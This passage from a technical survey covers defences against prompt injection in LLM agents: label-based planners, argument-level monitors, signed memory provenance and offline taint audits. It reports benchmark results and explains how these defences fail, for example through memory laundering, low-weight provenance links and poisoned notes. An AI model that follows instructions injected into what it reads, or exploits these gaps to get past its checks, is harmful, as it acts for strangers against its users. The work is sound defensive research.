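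The exception for reading tools can also let secrets leak. An and colleagues treat a visit to an attacker's website as harmless, but the web address can carry a secret, much as the DNS lookup did in the Claude Code case. If the database key is in the context, a read-only call can therefore disclose it, and IPIGuard has no confidentiality labels to prevent this.

### Estimating which text mattered

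Zhong and colleagues' system, RTBAS, lets the planner read ordinary text and tries to work out what each step needs. Before every step, a screener goes through the history and picks out the relevant pieces. The software joins their labels, using the same rule as before, to get a label for the step:

ℓ = ⨆ { ℓ_*m* : the screener judges *m* relevant }.

It then masks every piece *m* for which ℓ_*m* ⋢ ℓ, and the planner writes its next action from what remains. In the deployment example, the screener should pick the engineer's request and leave out the email. The label is then trusted, the planner doesn't receive the email at that step, and the call passes. In the thank-you note example, the software would mask the secrets file.

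The masking matters more than the screener's accuracy. If the screener wrongly includes the email, the step becomes untrusted and the agent has to ask for confirmation. If it wrongly leaves the email out, the planner lacks information and may fail the task. Either way, the planner cannot act on the email's words under a trusted label. The screener reads the email, so a stranger may affect which label it picks, but that gives the stranger much less power than controlling the call would.

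Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a language model prompted to list the relevant pieces. The other uses a small open model to estimate how much each word of the input affected a draft answer, and a classifier then uses those scores to mark each piece as relevant or not. The classifier was right 81% of the time in an offline test. Its training data came from 40 AgentDojo cases, so its score on AgentDojo may be inflated.

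RTBAS blocked every attack that violated its policy, but the result depended on the labels. In one workspace case, the benchmark's attack was in text labelled as the user's own, and RTBAS didn't track it. On Slack tasks, success dropped to 22% with the language-model screener and 33% with the classifier, because many of them involve reading an untrusted website and acting on it. The tests skipped every suspicious call, whereas a real user could have approved some. Screening with a language model roughly doubled the cost and running time of the banking tasks.

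An earlier method, from Siddiqui and colleagues' *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2024), looks for a smaller set of inputs that would produce a similar answer. According to Costa and colleagues, the software regenerates the answer from that smaller set and gives the new answer only those inputs' labels. Zhong and colleagues object that the search takes a lot of computation. Even the optimised version needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical set of four to six label levels. It also labels only the answer and has no rules for an agent's later tool calls.

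Both methods remove the excluded text before generating the output. If the software instead kept the original answer and dropped the labels of inputs that seemed unimportant, the guarantee would be only as reliable as the estimate of their importance. *GIF* (2026) refines this estimate by measuring how much the model's output probabilities shift when the internal representation of a piece of text changes slightly. A large enough shift can trigger a policy intervention. Because the method measures only the effect of slight changes, a small shift doesn't rule out that a very different email would have changed the answer a great deal.

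*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's judgement only when data is about to leave. Its system, FlowSeal, runs outside the agent's control and intercepts every write or share. When needed, a separate model compares the outgoing text with the protected records. It could let the thank-you note through because the note contains nothing from the secrets file. The agent can't skip this comparison, but the model can get it wrong. In tests where people tried to obtain private data, between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items leaked, depending on the test. The tests did not cover prompt injection.

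### Checking each argument

Suppose the deployment tool takes a version number and a release note, and the engineer wants the note to quote the customer's complaint. A rule requiring every argument to be trusted would block this call, but quoting the complaint is harmless as long as the complaint doesn't determine the version number.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, built a monitor called PACT around this distinction. Each argument has a role, such as target, command, credential or content. Each value *v* has a set of sources O(*v*) and a trust level τ(*v*). When the agent combines two values, PACT takes the union of their sources and the lower of their trust levels. An argument passes if

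τ(*v*) ≥ τ_min and O(*v*) ∩ F = ∅,

where τ_min is the minimum trust for that argument and F is its set of forbidden sources. PACT can also require extra conditions, such as a validation step. The customer's words may then fill the release note but not the version field.

In 17 hand-built scenarios where PACT was given the true source of every value, it blocked all the attacks and none of the legitimate calls. In a separate test, removing the roles cut task success from 100% to 40%. Removing tracking across steps cut security from 100% to 80%, because untrusted text could pass through an intermediate tool and then appear trusted.

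FIDES seems able to make this distinction, although Fan and colleagues say that neither it nor CaMeL can because both check a tool call as a whole. Costa and colleagues describe a FIDES policy for a messaging tool that requires a trusted recipient but allows an untrusted message. The more important difference is how the systems determine where a value came from. FIDES keeps untrusted text in variables with labels attached. PACT lets the planner read the text, then infers each argument's source by matching strings, applying rules of thumb and, in unclear cases, using a language model. PACT's check is deterministic, but it relies partly on these inferences, which can be wrong. On 20 real MCP tools, PACT identified an argument's source correctly 77.4% of the time and its role 87.1% of the time.

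PACT also doesn't protect the decision to call a tool. Suppose a customer's email persuades the agent to deploy an old version with a known flaw, and the agent takes the version number from the company's own release list. Every argument is then trusted, so PACT allows the call, which a context-wide label would have blocked.

In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tries to close this gap by requiring authority for the call itself as well as for each protected field. A tool name taken from a trusted list still counts as untrusted if untrusted text led the model to choose it. The system rejects calls whose influences are unknown. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) similarly treats a value from an unidentified source as if an attacker had supplied it. In Santos-Grueiro's 400 coding runs, no unauthorised field, effect or call got through, and 231 runs completed the task safely.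 The guarantee again depends on a complete record of influence, which is hard to get once the planner has read everything.

### Reading the AgentDojo scores together

The table shows results without and with each defence. For the two rows from Costa and colleagues, task success is the unweighted average of the four environments.

| Defence | Model | Task success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
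| Context-wide label (Costa and colleagues, 2025) | GPT-4o | 84.3% → 41.9% | 152 attacks → 0 |
| FIDES (Costa and colleagues, 2025) | GPT-4o | 84.3% → 50.0% | 152 attacks → 0 |
| RTBAS, language-model screener (Zhong and colleagues, 2025) | GPT-4o | 10% lower | none that broke the policy |
| IPIGuard (An and colleagues, 2025) | GPT-4o-mini | 68.0% → 67.0% | 27.2% → 0.6% |
| CaMeL (Fan and colleagues, 2026) | GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% → 30.9% | 11.1% → 0% |
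| PACT (Fan and colleagues, 2026) | GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% → 46.4% | 11.1% → 0% |

These results don't support a ranking of the systems. The last three rows use the same model, yet the undefended agent's scores differ between the two papers. An and colleagues' attack figure comes from 629 pairs and the strongest of the four attacks they tried. Fan and colleagues used 27 attack tasks, so 11.1% is three successful attacks. On two of their other models, Qwen-max and Qwen2.5-72B, only one attack succeeded against the undefended agent, which leaves little room to show that a defence works.

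Fan and colleagues' figures for FIDES are also odd. On GPT-4o-mini, FIDES stopped no more attacks than no defence did, whereas Costa and colleagues found no violations with the policy checks on. The two versions of FIDES presumably enforced different policies. Fan and colleagues also report PACT's security on Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus as 96.3% in one place and 100% in another.

The defences that scored zero don't all offer the same assurance. FIDES, CaMeL and RTBAS keep a deterministic guarantee like the basic planner's, under the same conditions. PACT's result also depends on its guesses about where values came from, and Fan and colleagues say that attacks on those guesses fall outside the guarantee. IPIGuard gives a firm guarantee about which state-changing tools can run and a much weaker one about their arguments. None of these experiments tested the defence against an attacker who kept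 adapting to it, and I expect the differences would show in such a test.

### Asking for fewer approvals

The burden of a security measure includes requests for human approval as well as blocked calls. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identified 15 production systems that pause to ask a person for approval, most of them for individual commands or calls. An agent without labels may complete more tasks than one with labels only because a person is approving all its actions.

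In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri and colleagues therefore count the approvals an agent needs from the user. Their agent, Prudentia, is built on FIDES, but its planner is given the labels and the policies. Before the planner opens a variable, it must explain why and list the tool calls it expects to make next. It can also ask the user to endorse the variable's contents. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals.

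The newest model they tested was GPT-5. The approvals below are totals for all successfully completed AgentDojo tasks, averaged over repeated runs.

| Agent | Tasks completed with approvals | Approvals | Tasks completed without any |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Context-wide label | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

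This makes label tracking look much better than the earlier comparisons did, because those compared a protected agent working alone with an unprotected one that, in practice, a person would often be watching. But the gains depend on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed more approvals than FIDES (23.8 against 7.8) and completed fewer tasks without needing any. It also used roughly two to three times as many input tokens.

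The AgentDojo runs contained no attacks, and the approval counts assume that a person would approve every call in a successful run. Kolluri and colleagues did test attacks on WASP, a benchmark for browser agents. Attackers diverted the unprotected agent in up to 61.1% of cases and never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. In these tests, however, the user only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post, so the planner never had to read the untrusted text.

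Endorsement also makes each decision riskier. If the email with ten jobs contains an eleventh that the user overlooks, the agent can carry it out without asking again. Approving each call is tedious, but it gives the user another chance to notice. *APPA* (2026) keeps exceptions narrower. Its monitor uses the company's registered workflows to work out permitted ways past a block, and each ruling applies to a single call.

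### When the email is the instruction

If the engineer tells the support agent to do whatever the customer's email asks, better tracking can't help, because the email is supposed to determine the action. In many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed, the agent likewise had to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and the policy blocked the payment as intended.

An and colleagues argue that users shouldn't tell agents to act on outside text at all, because an attacker's request then looks just like part of the job. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes the need for such instructions more seriously, since people give agents incomplete instructions and expect them to find the rest as they work, including in tool descriptions and skills. The paper compares this to a web page that loads someone else's code. The page's owner can specify which sites may supply scripts, and the browser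 can confine outside content to a restricted frame. Agents have no good equivalent, because it is hard to establish where an instruction came from, and the limits on what it may do often rely on the model's own behaviour.

The restricted answers in FIDES partly solve this problem. The company could write a short list of actions, such as opening a support ticket or sending the status of the customer's own order, and let the quarantined model choose from it after reading the email. A stranger could trigger anything on the list, so the company should include only actions it would let any stranger request, which excludes deploying a new version of the product.

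## Taint in memory and across sessions

The checks described so far assume that the software still has its labels when the agent acts, and memory breaks that assumption. Suppose that on Monday a customer's email claims that going back to version 4.1 cures login failures. The support agent saves a note that reads "For login failures, deploy 4.1", and the software discards its labels when the session ends. On Thursday an engineer asks the agent to fix a login failure. The agent retrieves the note and deploys 4.1, an old version with a known flaw. The context label would have blocked that call on Monday, but Thursday's context contains only the engineer's request and the agent's own note, with no label linking the note to the customer's email.

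In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out that summarising can remove both the source of a text and the suspicious wording a filter would look for. In one of their tests, the small model Qwen2.5-3B wrote notes from AgentDojo material. Only 8.3% of the attacks led to an unauthorised action later, but in 99.0% of cases the note presented outside text as the user's history or an established procedure, so a low attack rate doesn't show that a memory is clean.

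### What to store and what to restore

A note can lose its label when the agent writes it, while it is in storage, or when the agent retrieves or uses it. When the agent writes a note, the software has to give it the label of everything that went into it, as Costa and colleagues' formula does, and save that label with the note. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, object that FIDES keeps its labels for only one execution. NeuroTaint, from Cai and colleagues, saves its taint records when a session ends and reloads them later, but Ouyang and Hou note that someone with write access to the store could alter them. When the agent retrieves the note, the software has to restore the label before the planner reads the text, and the check at the tool has to use the label.

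For Monday's note, a full record would look roughly like this:

| Field | Value | Why the software needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | customer's email, summarised by the support agent | to set the first label |
| Labels | untrusted; readable by support staff | to check later tool calls |
| Parents | the email and any notes in the context | to trace and delete what came from them |
| Owner | the support team | to decide who may retrieve the note |
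| Signature | covers the text and every other field | to detect changes |

A note's text can't replace these fields. *MAP-Graph* (2026) points out that a search scoring only a note's content can't detect whether one of the note's ancestors is private, untrusted or revoked.

The software also has to fill in the fields itself, because a model can write "confirmed by the user" in a note even if the user never confirmed it. Xu and colleagues tested notes that mentioned their sources in the text, with no check before the tool ran. Attacks still succeeded in 96.7% of synthetic cases with notes written by Qwen2.5-3B and in all of them with notes written by Llama3-8B.

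### How MemLineage tracks a note

MemLineage gives each writer, such as the user, the agent or a tool, a private key for signing entries. A log that only allows additions stores a fingerprint of each entry's identifier and signature. The log is a Merkle tree, so anyone can confirm that it contains an entry without having a copy of the whole log.

Signatures don't solve the problem with Monday's note. The agent really did write it, so the signature is valid. MemLineage therefore also records derivation. When the agent writes an entry *c*, the software links it to each earlier entry *p* that was in the context and gives the link a weight *w*(*p*, *c*) between 0 and 1 for how much *p* influenced *c*. Trust levels run from 0 (trusted) through 1 (derived from trusted entries) and 2 (derived from untrusted ones) to 3 (external). The new entry's level is

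trust(*c*) = max { trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ },

where τ is a threshold chosen by the company. If the email is at level 3, its link to the note has weight 0.9 and τ is 0.3, the note is also at level 3. Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted ancestor makes every later entry in a chain untrusted as long as each link's weight exceeds τ, however many sessions the chain crosses.

The simplest way to set the weights is to give everything in the context a weight of 1. Alternatively, a second model can score each parent's influence, or software with access to the first model's internals can measure that model's attention to each parent.

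On Thursday, MemLineage checks the note's signature and its place in the log, and drops the note if either check fails. Otherwise, it puts the trust level in markers around the text. When the agent calls a sensitive tool, a gate finds the memory entries that the call's arguments mention and takes the worst level among them. Since "4.1" comes from a level 3 note, the gate can refuse the deployment or ask the engineer. It can also remove the note and have the agent try again, or substitute a version number from a source the company allows to set that argument. The agent may still use the note to answer a question about what customers have reported.

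The gate starts from the call's arguments, so it seems to have the same gap as PACT. A note that only persuades the agent to deploy might not count against the call.

The guarantee also requires the company to trust the computer running the agent, the MemLineage code, the signing keys, the registry of public keys and the language model. MemLineage's labels cover only integrity, so they don't control who may read a secret in a note.

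### How well MemLineage worked

Ouyang and Hou's main test used scripted attacks and no live model. They compared MemLineage with no defence and with signatures alone:

| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry from an unregistered writer | succeeds | blocked | blocked |
| Poisoned entry saved under the agent's name | succeeds | succeeds | blocked |
| Outside text that the agent summarises and saves | succeeds | succeeds | blocked |

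These results show that the mechanism does what its rules specify, but they don't measure how often real attacks would succeed. The tests with live models were small. In a two-session task much like the Monday note, GPT-5.3-Codex made the harmful call in 25% of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. The 95% interval for the rate with MemLineage extends up to 16%.

MemLineage was also tested against six banking attacks from AgentDojo. With an agent deliberately set up to trust tool output, all six attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with MemLineage. The agent completed two of the six user tasks when MemLineage only refused bad calls, and four when it replaced their arguments with trusted ones. However, the trusted values came from the benchmark's own answers, and a company would need another reliable source for them. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle,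 because checking and labelling eight retrieved entries took about 0.7 milliseconds.

The weights are the weak point. If no parent's weight exceeds τ, MemLineage treats the new entry as trusted. Ouyang and Hou show three ways to exploit this default:

- If the agent saves a note without recording the email as a parent, the note counts as trusted.
- With τ at 0.3, an email whose influence scores only 0.2 drops out of the calculation, even though it did contribute.
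- Repeated summarising can weaken the links. If the weights are 0.9 · 0.7^(*K*−1) at step *K*, the fifth is about 0.22, and the untrusted label disappears there.

That rate of decay is the paper's assumption, so a real model's scores could fall faster or slower. The assumed decay still shows why a threshold that works for one summary may fail after five.

In the tests, stricter settings closed all three gaps. One setting blocks any sensitive action based on a note with no recorded parents. It also blocked one of the four legitimate tasks, in which a user had saved a direct reminder to send an email.

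### How SPA reuses results without showing them

SPA, from Girrens and Wang, doesn't need to estimate influence because it never shows stored text to the planner. It splits each saved result into the value, its security labels, and a description for the planner. The description contains the data format, the purpose of the step that produced the result, what the result means, and which request it came from. The planner wrote the purpose and meaning in an earlier call, before any tool ran, so the email couldn't affect their wording.

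The planner runs only once per request. Suppose that on Thursday the engineer asks for the version the customer recommended. The plan might be:

```
note = retrieve(saved_summary)
version = ask_quarantined_model("Which version?", note)
deploy(version)
```

Before anything runs, the checker looks up the saved label. If *a* is the stored item and *x* is the variable that will hold it, then

λ(*x*) = λ_stored(*a*) ⊔ pc,

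so the value returns with its old restrictions and any that come from the plan's branches. The quarantined model's answer inherits those restrictions, and SPA rejects the deployment. If the engineer asks for version 4.2 by number, the plan doesn't need the note and can pass. After a rejection, SPA ends the request instead of asking the planner to try again, because repeated feedback could help an unsafe plan get through.

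To test reuse, Girrens and Wang split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five requests that depend on earlier results. They called the new benchmark AgentDojo-MQ and used GPT-5.4-nano as the planner.

| Version of SPA | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success | Earlier results reused when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label checks, stored text visible | 65.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| No label checks, stored text hidden | 62.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% |
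| Label checks, stored text hidden | 35.3% | 0.2% | 89.9% |

Hiding the text reduced performance only slightly, and the planner could usually find the result it needed from the description. The label checks reduced performance far more, again mainly because of the integrity rule. The last row's 0.2% includes two runs that the benchmark counted as attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan.

The security results provide little evidence about delayed attacks. Almost none succeeded even with stored text visible and no label checks, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used wasn't designed for memory. Each series of requests also ran in one continuous session, so the tests didn't measure whether labels survive a restart.

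SPA tracks confidentiality as well as integrity, and it derives its labels from the plan's structure, so no model has to score influence. But it relies on attackers not reaching its label store, which MemLineage's signatures would help protect. Combining signed storage with SPA's planning seems possible, though task completion would still be low.

### Summaries that mix sources

Suppose the agent merges the customer's email and the company's release list into one note, which names 4.1 as the customer's suggestion and 4.2 as the current release. SPA gives the whole note the lowest integrity and the highest confidentiality of its sources. This is safe, but the agent can no longer use the note to justify a deployment, even the part that came from the release list. To limit this label creep, *AgentKernel* (2026) labels each memory item separately rather than the whole session.

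Xu and colleagues' system, PPMF, divides a note further, into claims. A claim *q* in a note can have no more authority than its least trusted supporting source:

auth(*q*) ≤ min { auth(*o*) : *o* supports *q* }.

The claim about 4.2 keeps the authority of the release list, while the claim about 4.1 gets only the authority of the email. PPMF finds the sources using recorded identifiers. If that fails, it matches the tool's arguments to the stored records. If several sources match, it uses the least trusted one.

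The rule doesn't cover omissions. The email might lead the model to leave version 4.3 out of the note, and the claim about 4.2 would still appear to be based only on the release list.

With notes written by Qwen2.5-14B, 93.3% of 30 synthetic attacks succeeded without a defence. PPMF blocked all 30 and allowed all 12 legitimate actions. The legitimate actions came with recorded user confirmations, which PPMF's policy requires for any action with outside effects, so the test doesn't measure how often users would have to confirm an action.

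*SAFE-Mem* (2026) also labels individual claims by the effect they would have if the agent adopted them. If an outside document claims to grant the agent a permission, SAFE-Mem stores that claim as a description.

### Shared memory and credentials in notes

If several agents or users share a store, a note also needs an owner and a list of permitted readers. In an example from Qu and colleagues, an agent retrieves a private budget for one user and later reveals it to another. *Always-On Agents* (2026) proposes that writing information to shared memory should never silently widen the set of people who can use it. AgentKernel makes memory private by default and never shares highly sensitive items automatically.

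If the support agent writes the database key into a note, the note needs the same confidentiality label as the secrets file. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep such notes for many people. They put 763 logins from 99 simulated users into one store. For 84.7% of the apps that a task needed, the retrieved notes included another user's login. Only separate stores for each user eliminated this exposure.

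Agents rarely acted on those logins in ordinary retrieval, at most 3 times in 60 runs. In a stress test, So and colleagues replaced the user's own login with another person's and presented it as the user's record. Seven models used it in 80% to 94% of runs. Naming the owner in each note reduced misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1, but naming the wrong owner brought most of it back. The owner's name therefore has to come from an authenticated session, not from the model's guess.

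This looks inconsistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that written source descriptions didn't stop attacks. The results probably differ because So and colleagues' tests had no attacker. A clear label can prevent an accidental mix-up, but it can't force the agent to ignore text written to steer it.

### Deletion, key rotation and old notes

When the company discovers that Monday's email was malicious, deleting the note isn't enough, because the agent may have copied its advice into a troubleshooting guide or a saved plan. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that recovery has to cover all the derived content that can be found.

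*Stashbird* (2026) does this using recorded parents. It removes the deleted item from the list of sources behind each stored relation, deletes relations with no sources left, and withdraws affected summaries until it has rebuilt them. This depends on the lists being complete. *MemShift* (2026) notes that a record of what an agent read only approximates what its output depended on. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), no method yet guarantees that a deleted entry's influence is gone.

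Some systems keep revoked entries available on purpose. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) found that the memory system Graphiti returns them by default. Zep CE, which uses the same engine, returns them without marking them as revoked. An agent could then follow a revoked rule, such as one allowing it to delete audit logs after 24 hours.

MemLineage records each deletion as a new log entry and keeps the old fingerprint, so nobody can secretly rewrite the history. The fingerprint doesn't contain the note's text, so the company still has to erase that text from the store. If the note contained the database key, the company should also replace the key, since deleting the note can't recover copies that have already been sent elsewhere.

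MemLineage's registry rejects duplicate registrations and has a separate command for replacing a key, which makes it harder to attach an attacker's key to an existing writer. But after a key change, retrieval drops notes signed with the old key unless the company keeps the old public key to check them or signs them again with their labels and parents intact.

Notes written before labelling began have no such history to preserve. If the company signed them in bulk without parents or an external label, MemLineage's default rule would treat Monday's note as trusted. PPMF instead gives missing fields the most restrictive values. When Xu and colleagues removed 20% of the provenance data, no attacks succeeded, but the success rate for legitimate actions fell to 81.4%. False data was more dangerous than missing data, since forging 10% of confirmations let 8.8% of attacks succeed. Old notes should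 therefore start as untrusted, even though some useful ones will need review.

### Permanent taint or relabelling

Permanent taint is simple and hard to trick, but it makes memory less useful over time. Even if an engineer confirms that 4.1 fixes the login failure, the agent can't use the note to deploy it. Checking arguments separately helps somewhat. In Ouyang and Hou's tests of 13 actions with both trusted and untrusted material in the context, none were completed under a context-wide rule. Checking each argument allowed nine to be completed and blocked the attacker's values in all 13. Where the only source is untrusted, someone has to review it.

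*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the planner only a reference to untrusted memory until a reviewer approves the exact text for a particular tool. The reviewer sees that text, its source and the user's original instruction. The researchers proved, and checked in Lean, that hidden memory can affect the agent only through what the review screen shows and what the reviewer decides there. The proof doesn't show that reviewers decide correctly.

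Trojan Hippo is a benchmark in which text planted in one session takes effect in a later one. With a retrieval-based memory and no defence, attacks succeeded 80% of the time against Kimi-K2.5 and 20% against GPT-5.4. With PerMIT, they succeeded at most 10% of the time on any of four models, even when the reviewer approved everything, and never when a language model did the reviewing. The restricted access to memory seems to account for most of the improvement. The attackers didn't adapt their text to fool the reviewing models, so the zero success rate may not hold in practice.

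An approval can also last too long. In PerMIT, it applies to an exact value and tool but isn't limited to one task or period. If an engineer approves "4.1" for deployment, the agent can deploy that version months later without asking, even if someone has since found a flaw in it. Xu and colleagues' design allows approvals limited by user, target, type of action and expiry date, although their experiments used only yes-or-no approvals. Expiry dates mean more reviews, but that seems worthwhile for a deployment tool.

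PerMIT can spread the work of reviewing by counting approvals from different users. Once a shared entry has enough approvals for a tool, other users can use the entry with that tool without reviewing it themselves. In a simulated community of 120 users, this reduced the number of approvals per person by 38%. But a poisoned entry is more likely to pass if reviewers make the same mistakes. If one model reviews on behalf of everyone, ten approvals may provide little more assurance than one.

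## Reconstructing influence from execution logs

Labels and reviews help only if the company sets them up before the agent acts. Suppose it hasn't, and an engineer finds on Friday that the support agent went back to version 4.1 on Thursday. The engineer still has the trace, which is the log of the agent's prompts, tool calls, results and memory operations. In an offline audit, software analyzes the finished trace to work out which sources influenced which sinks. The audit can't undo the deployment, but it can show that a customer's email led to it. It also never blocks legitimate work, because it runs after the agent has finished.

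NeuroTaint, an auditing tool from Cai and colleagues, looks for two kinds of flow. In explicit propagation, content from the source reaches the sink, copied or reworded. In implicit influence, the source changes which action the agent takes, but none of its content appears in the call. Either kind can pass through the agent's memory and take effect days later. NeuroTaint doesn't determine whether the action was harmful, since untrusted text can influence harmless actions and agents can also do damage without it.

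### The provenance graph

The company lists its sources and sinks in a policy file. NeuroTaint then builds a provenance graph in which each node is a tool call, with its arguments, session and taint labels. Each edge has a taint label, the test that produced it and a confidence score.

For the return to 4.1, the path runs from the customer's email to Monday's note, then to Thursday's retrieval, and finally to the deployment. Retrieving the note restores the email's label but raises no alarm. NeuroTaint waits until the agent calls a sink, then collects every source with a path to that call.

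A path shows only that the email could have influenced the deployment, so NeuroTaint runs further tests on each source. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) makes the same point about program code, where finding a sensitive operation doesn't establish that outside input controls it.

NeuroTaint has to do some of its work while the agent is running, because it saves labels with the notes and adds markers to incoming text. If the engineer installed it on Friday, an audit of Thursday's log would have neither the labels nor the markers.

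### Tests for copied and reworded text

NeuroTaint has four tests for explicit propagation. It runs the cheapest first and stops when one succeeds.

1. **Canary.** When a source tool returns text, NeuroTaint appends a canary, a unique random string. If the string later appears in a sink's arguments, the agent copied it from that source. A missing canary proves nothing, because a model that rewrites a page can easily drop it.

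2. **Shared wording.** NeuroTaint finds the longest common subsequence (LCS) of the source and the argument and divides its length by the length of the shorter text:

   |LCS(source, argument)| / min(|source|, |argument|).

A ratio of 0.15 or more counts as a match. If the email contains "4.1" and the deployment argument is "4.1", the ratio is 3/3 = 1.

3. **Similar meaning.** A small model turns each text into a vector, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. With **e** for the vector, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

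   **e**(source) · **e**(argument) / (‖**e**(source)‖ ‖**e**(argument)‖).

   The threshold is 0.60 for ordinary text and 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.

4. **Chunk by chunk.** One relevant sentence barely changes the vector of a long web page. NeuroTaint therefore splits the source into chunks of a few sentences and compares each chunk with the argument.

The research memo with the reworded patient note is an explicit case that the first two tests miss. The third test links the note to the memo because their embeddings are similar.

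The second test can match text that the agent didn't use. A subsequence can normally skip characters, so almost any short argument would match a long page. Cai and colleagues' examples refer to contiguous overlap, which suggests that the program looks for an unbroken run of characters. Even then, "4.1" would match both the company's release list and the customer's email, and the test wouldn't show which one the agent had used.

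The low threshold also affects an example that Cai and colleagues give for the fourth test. A long page about quarterly results contains one sentence asking for copies to go to an outside address, and the agent's email then includes that address. The address and the word before it make up at least a quarter of the argument, so the second test should already have caught the flow.

### Testing for implicit influence

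Suppose the customer's email only complains about the current release. The agent decides to go back a version and takes the number 4.1 from the company's release list. The deployment call contains nothing from the email, so all four tests fail to link them. Because the graph still has a path from the email to the call, NeuroTaint moves on to a counterfactual test:

1. It copies the agent's context and replaces the email with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found."
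2. It gives both versions to a language model that acts as a judge.
3. The judge predicts whether the agent would still have called the deployment tool with "4.1" in the neutral version, and reports its confidence from 0 to 1.
4. If the judge answers no, NeuroTaint reports implicit influence.

In symbols, let call(*C*) be the agent's call in context *C*, and let *C*[*s* → neutral] be the same context with source *s* neutralised. NeuroTaint looks for

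call(*C*) ≠ call(*C*[*s* → neutral]).

If the engineer had asked for 4.1 by number, the judge should answer yes and the email should drop out.

Cai and colleagues' main example of implicit influence is only partly implicit. A planted search result leads an agent to send its research to an outside address instead of running code as it normally would. The influence on the choice of tool is implicit, but the address in the call comes straight from the search result, so the shared-wording test should match it.

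Cai and colleagues describe the judge's confidence scores as self-reported and uncalibrated, so answers scored 0.9 aren't necessarily right 90% of the time.

### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues built TaintBench because they knew of no existing benchmark with labels for flows from source to sink. It has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, content from the source is supposed to reach or influence the sink. They ran the agent five times in each scenario, with GPT-4.1-mini as its model, and counted a flow as detected if the detector raised an alarm in at least three runs.

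Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of real flows that the detector finds, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921, a recall of 0.935 and an F1 of 0.928. FIDES, used as a detector, scored 0.505, 0.540 and 0.522. NeuroTaint raised 16 false alarms and missed 13 flows, compared with 106 and 92 for FIDES. Recall varied with the evidence needed to find the flow:

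| Evidence needed | Scenarios | NeuroTaint recall | FIDES recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 15 | 100% | 60.0% |
| Shared wording | 45 | 100% | 80.0% |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 88.2% | 47.1% |
| One chunk of a long source | 15 | 100% | 40.0% |
| Counterfactual test | 40 | 92.5% | 42.5% |

Ten of the 13 misses were in the "similar meaning" group, mostly where the agent had reworded the text several times. The other three were implicit cases. The 92.5% for implicit cases may not measure the judge alone, because the table groups scenarios by the evidence they were designed to need. If other implicit scenarios resemble the search-result example, text matching may have caught some of them.

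The number of false alarms understates the problem, because most come from one kind of scenario. TaintBench includes 14 scenarios in which the agent's output covers the same topic as the source but doesn't come from it, and NeuroTaint flagged all 14. It flagged only two of the other 186 scenarios without a flow. A similarity match ends the audit, so NeuroTaint never runs its counterfactual test to check whether the similar text came from the source.

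Other researchers remove passages from a model's context to examine where a response came from. One method in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) measures how much less likely the response becomes without a passage, to separate what the passage supplied from what the model already knew.

Flows will probably be much rarer in real logs than in TaintBench, where half the scenarios contain one. If 1% of the source–sink pairs in a company's logs were real flows, TaintBench's overall rates would give about eight false alarms for every correct one. Excluding the topical-overlap cases from those rates would bring the ratio to roughly one to one. A support agent's emails, notes and replies often cover the same topic, so its ratio may be closer to eight to one.

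To filter the alarms, Cai and colleagues had a second model review the 203 flagged scenarios and decide which actions to block. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked 179 of the 187 real flows and none of the 16 false alarms. Its instructions helped by listing topical overlap as a reason to answer "safe" and telling it to treat the benchmark's test markers as sensitive data.

### How much the comparison shows

The people who built NeuroTaint also built TaintBench, and they designed it around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint is meant to detect. Two of them checked all the scenario templates and some sample traces before computing any scores, which is a useful precaution but not independent labelling. The frameworks also share a set of templates, so the 400 scenarios partly repeat the same ideas.

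The detector's settings raise another doubt. Cai and colleagues used a much stricter similarity threshold, 0.95, for what they call "safe-control policies". If these are the scenarios without a flow, as the name suggests, the stricter threshold made NeuroTaint less likely to raise false alarms. A company auditing its own logs couldn't choose thresholds this way, because it wouldn't know in advance which logs contain a flow.

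FIDES is also a weak baseline. A detector that raised an alarm in every scenario would have an F1 of 0.667, above FIDES's 0.522. FIDES raised no alarms on four of the 20 frameworks, which may be because of a problem with how it was connected to them. Those four account for 40 of its 92 misses, and leaving them out raises its F1 to about 0.58.

FIDES is meant to restrict any call that untrusted text might have influenced, whether or not it did. Counting restricted calls that the text did not influence as false alarms therefore tests how well FIDES detects actual influence, which it wasn't designed to do.

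The tools nearly tied on two older benchmarks, whose labels mark unsafe actions rather than flows. Both scored at least 0.993 on InjecAgent and 0.760 on a subset of ToolEmu, so NeuroTaint's large lead comes entirely from TaintBench. The TaintBench result shows that NeuroTaint's tests can find many reworded and delayed flows that a simple path check misses, in about a quarter of a second per run. How well the tests would work on another team's traces is unknown.

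### When a stronger model runs the agent

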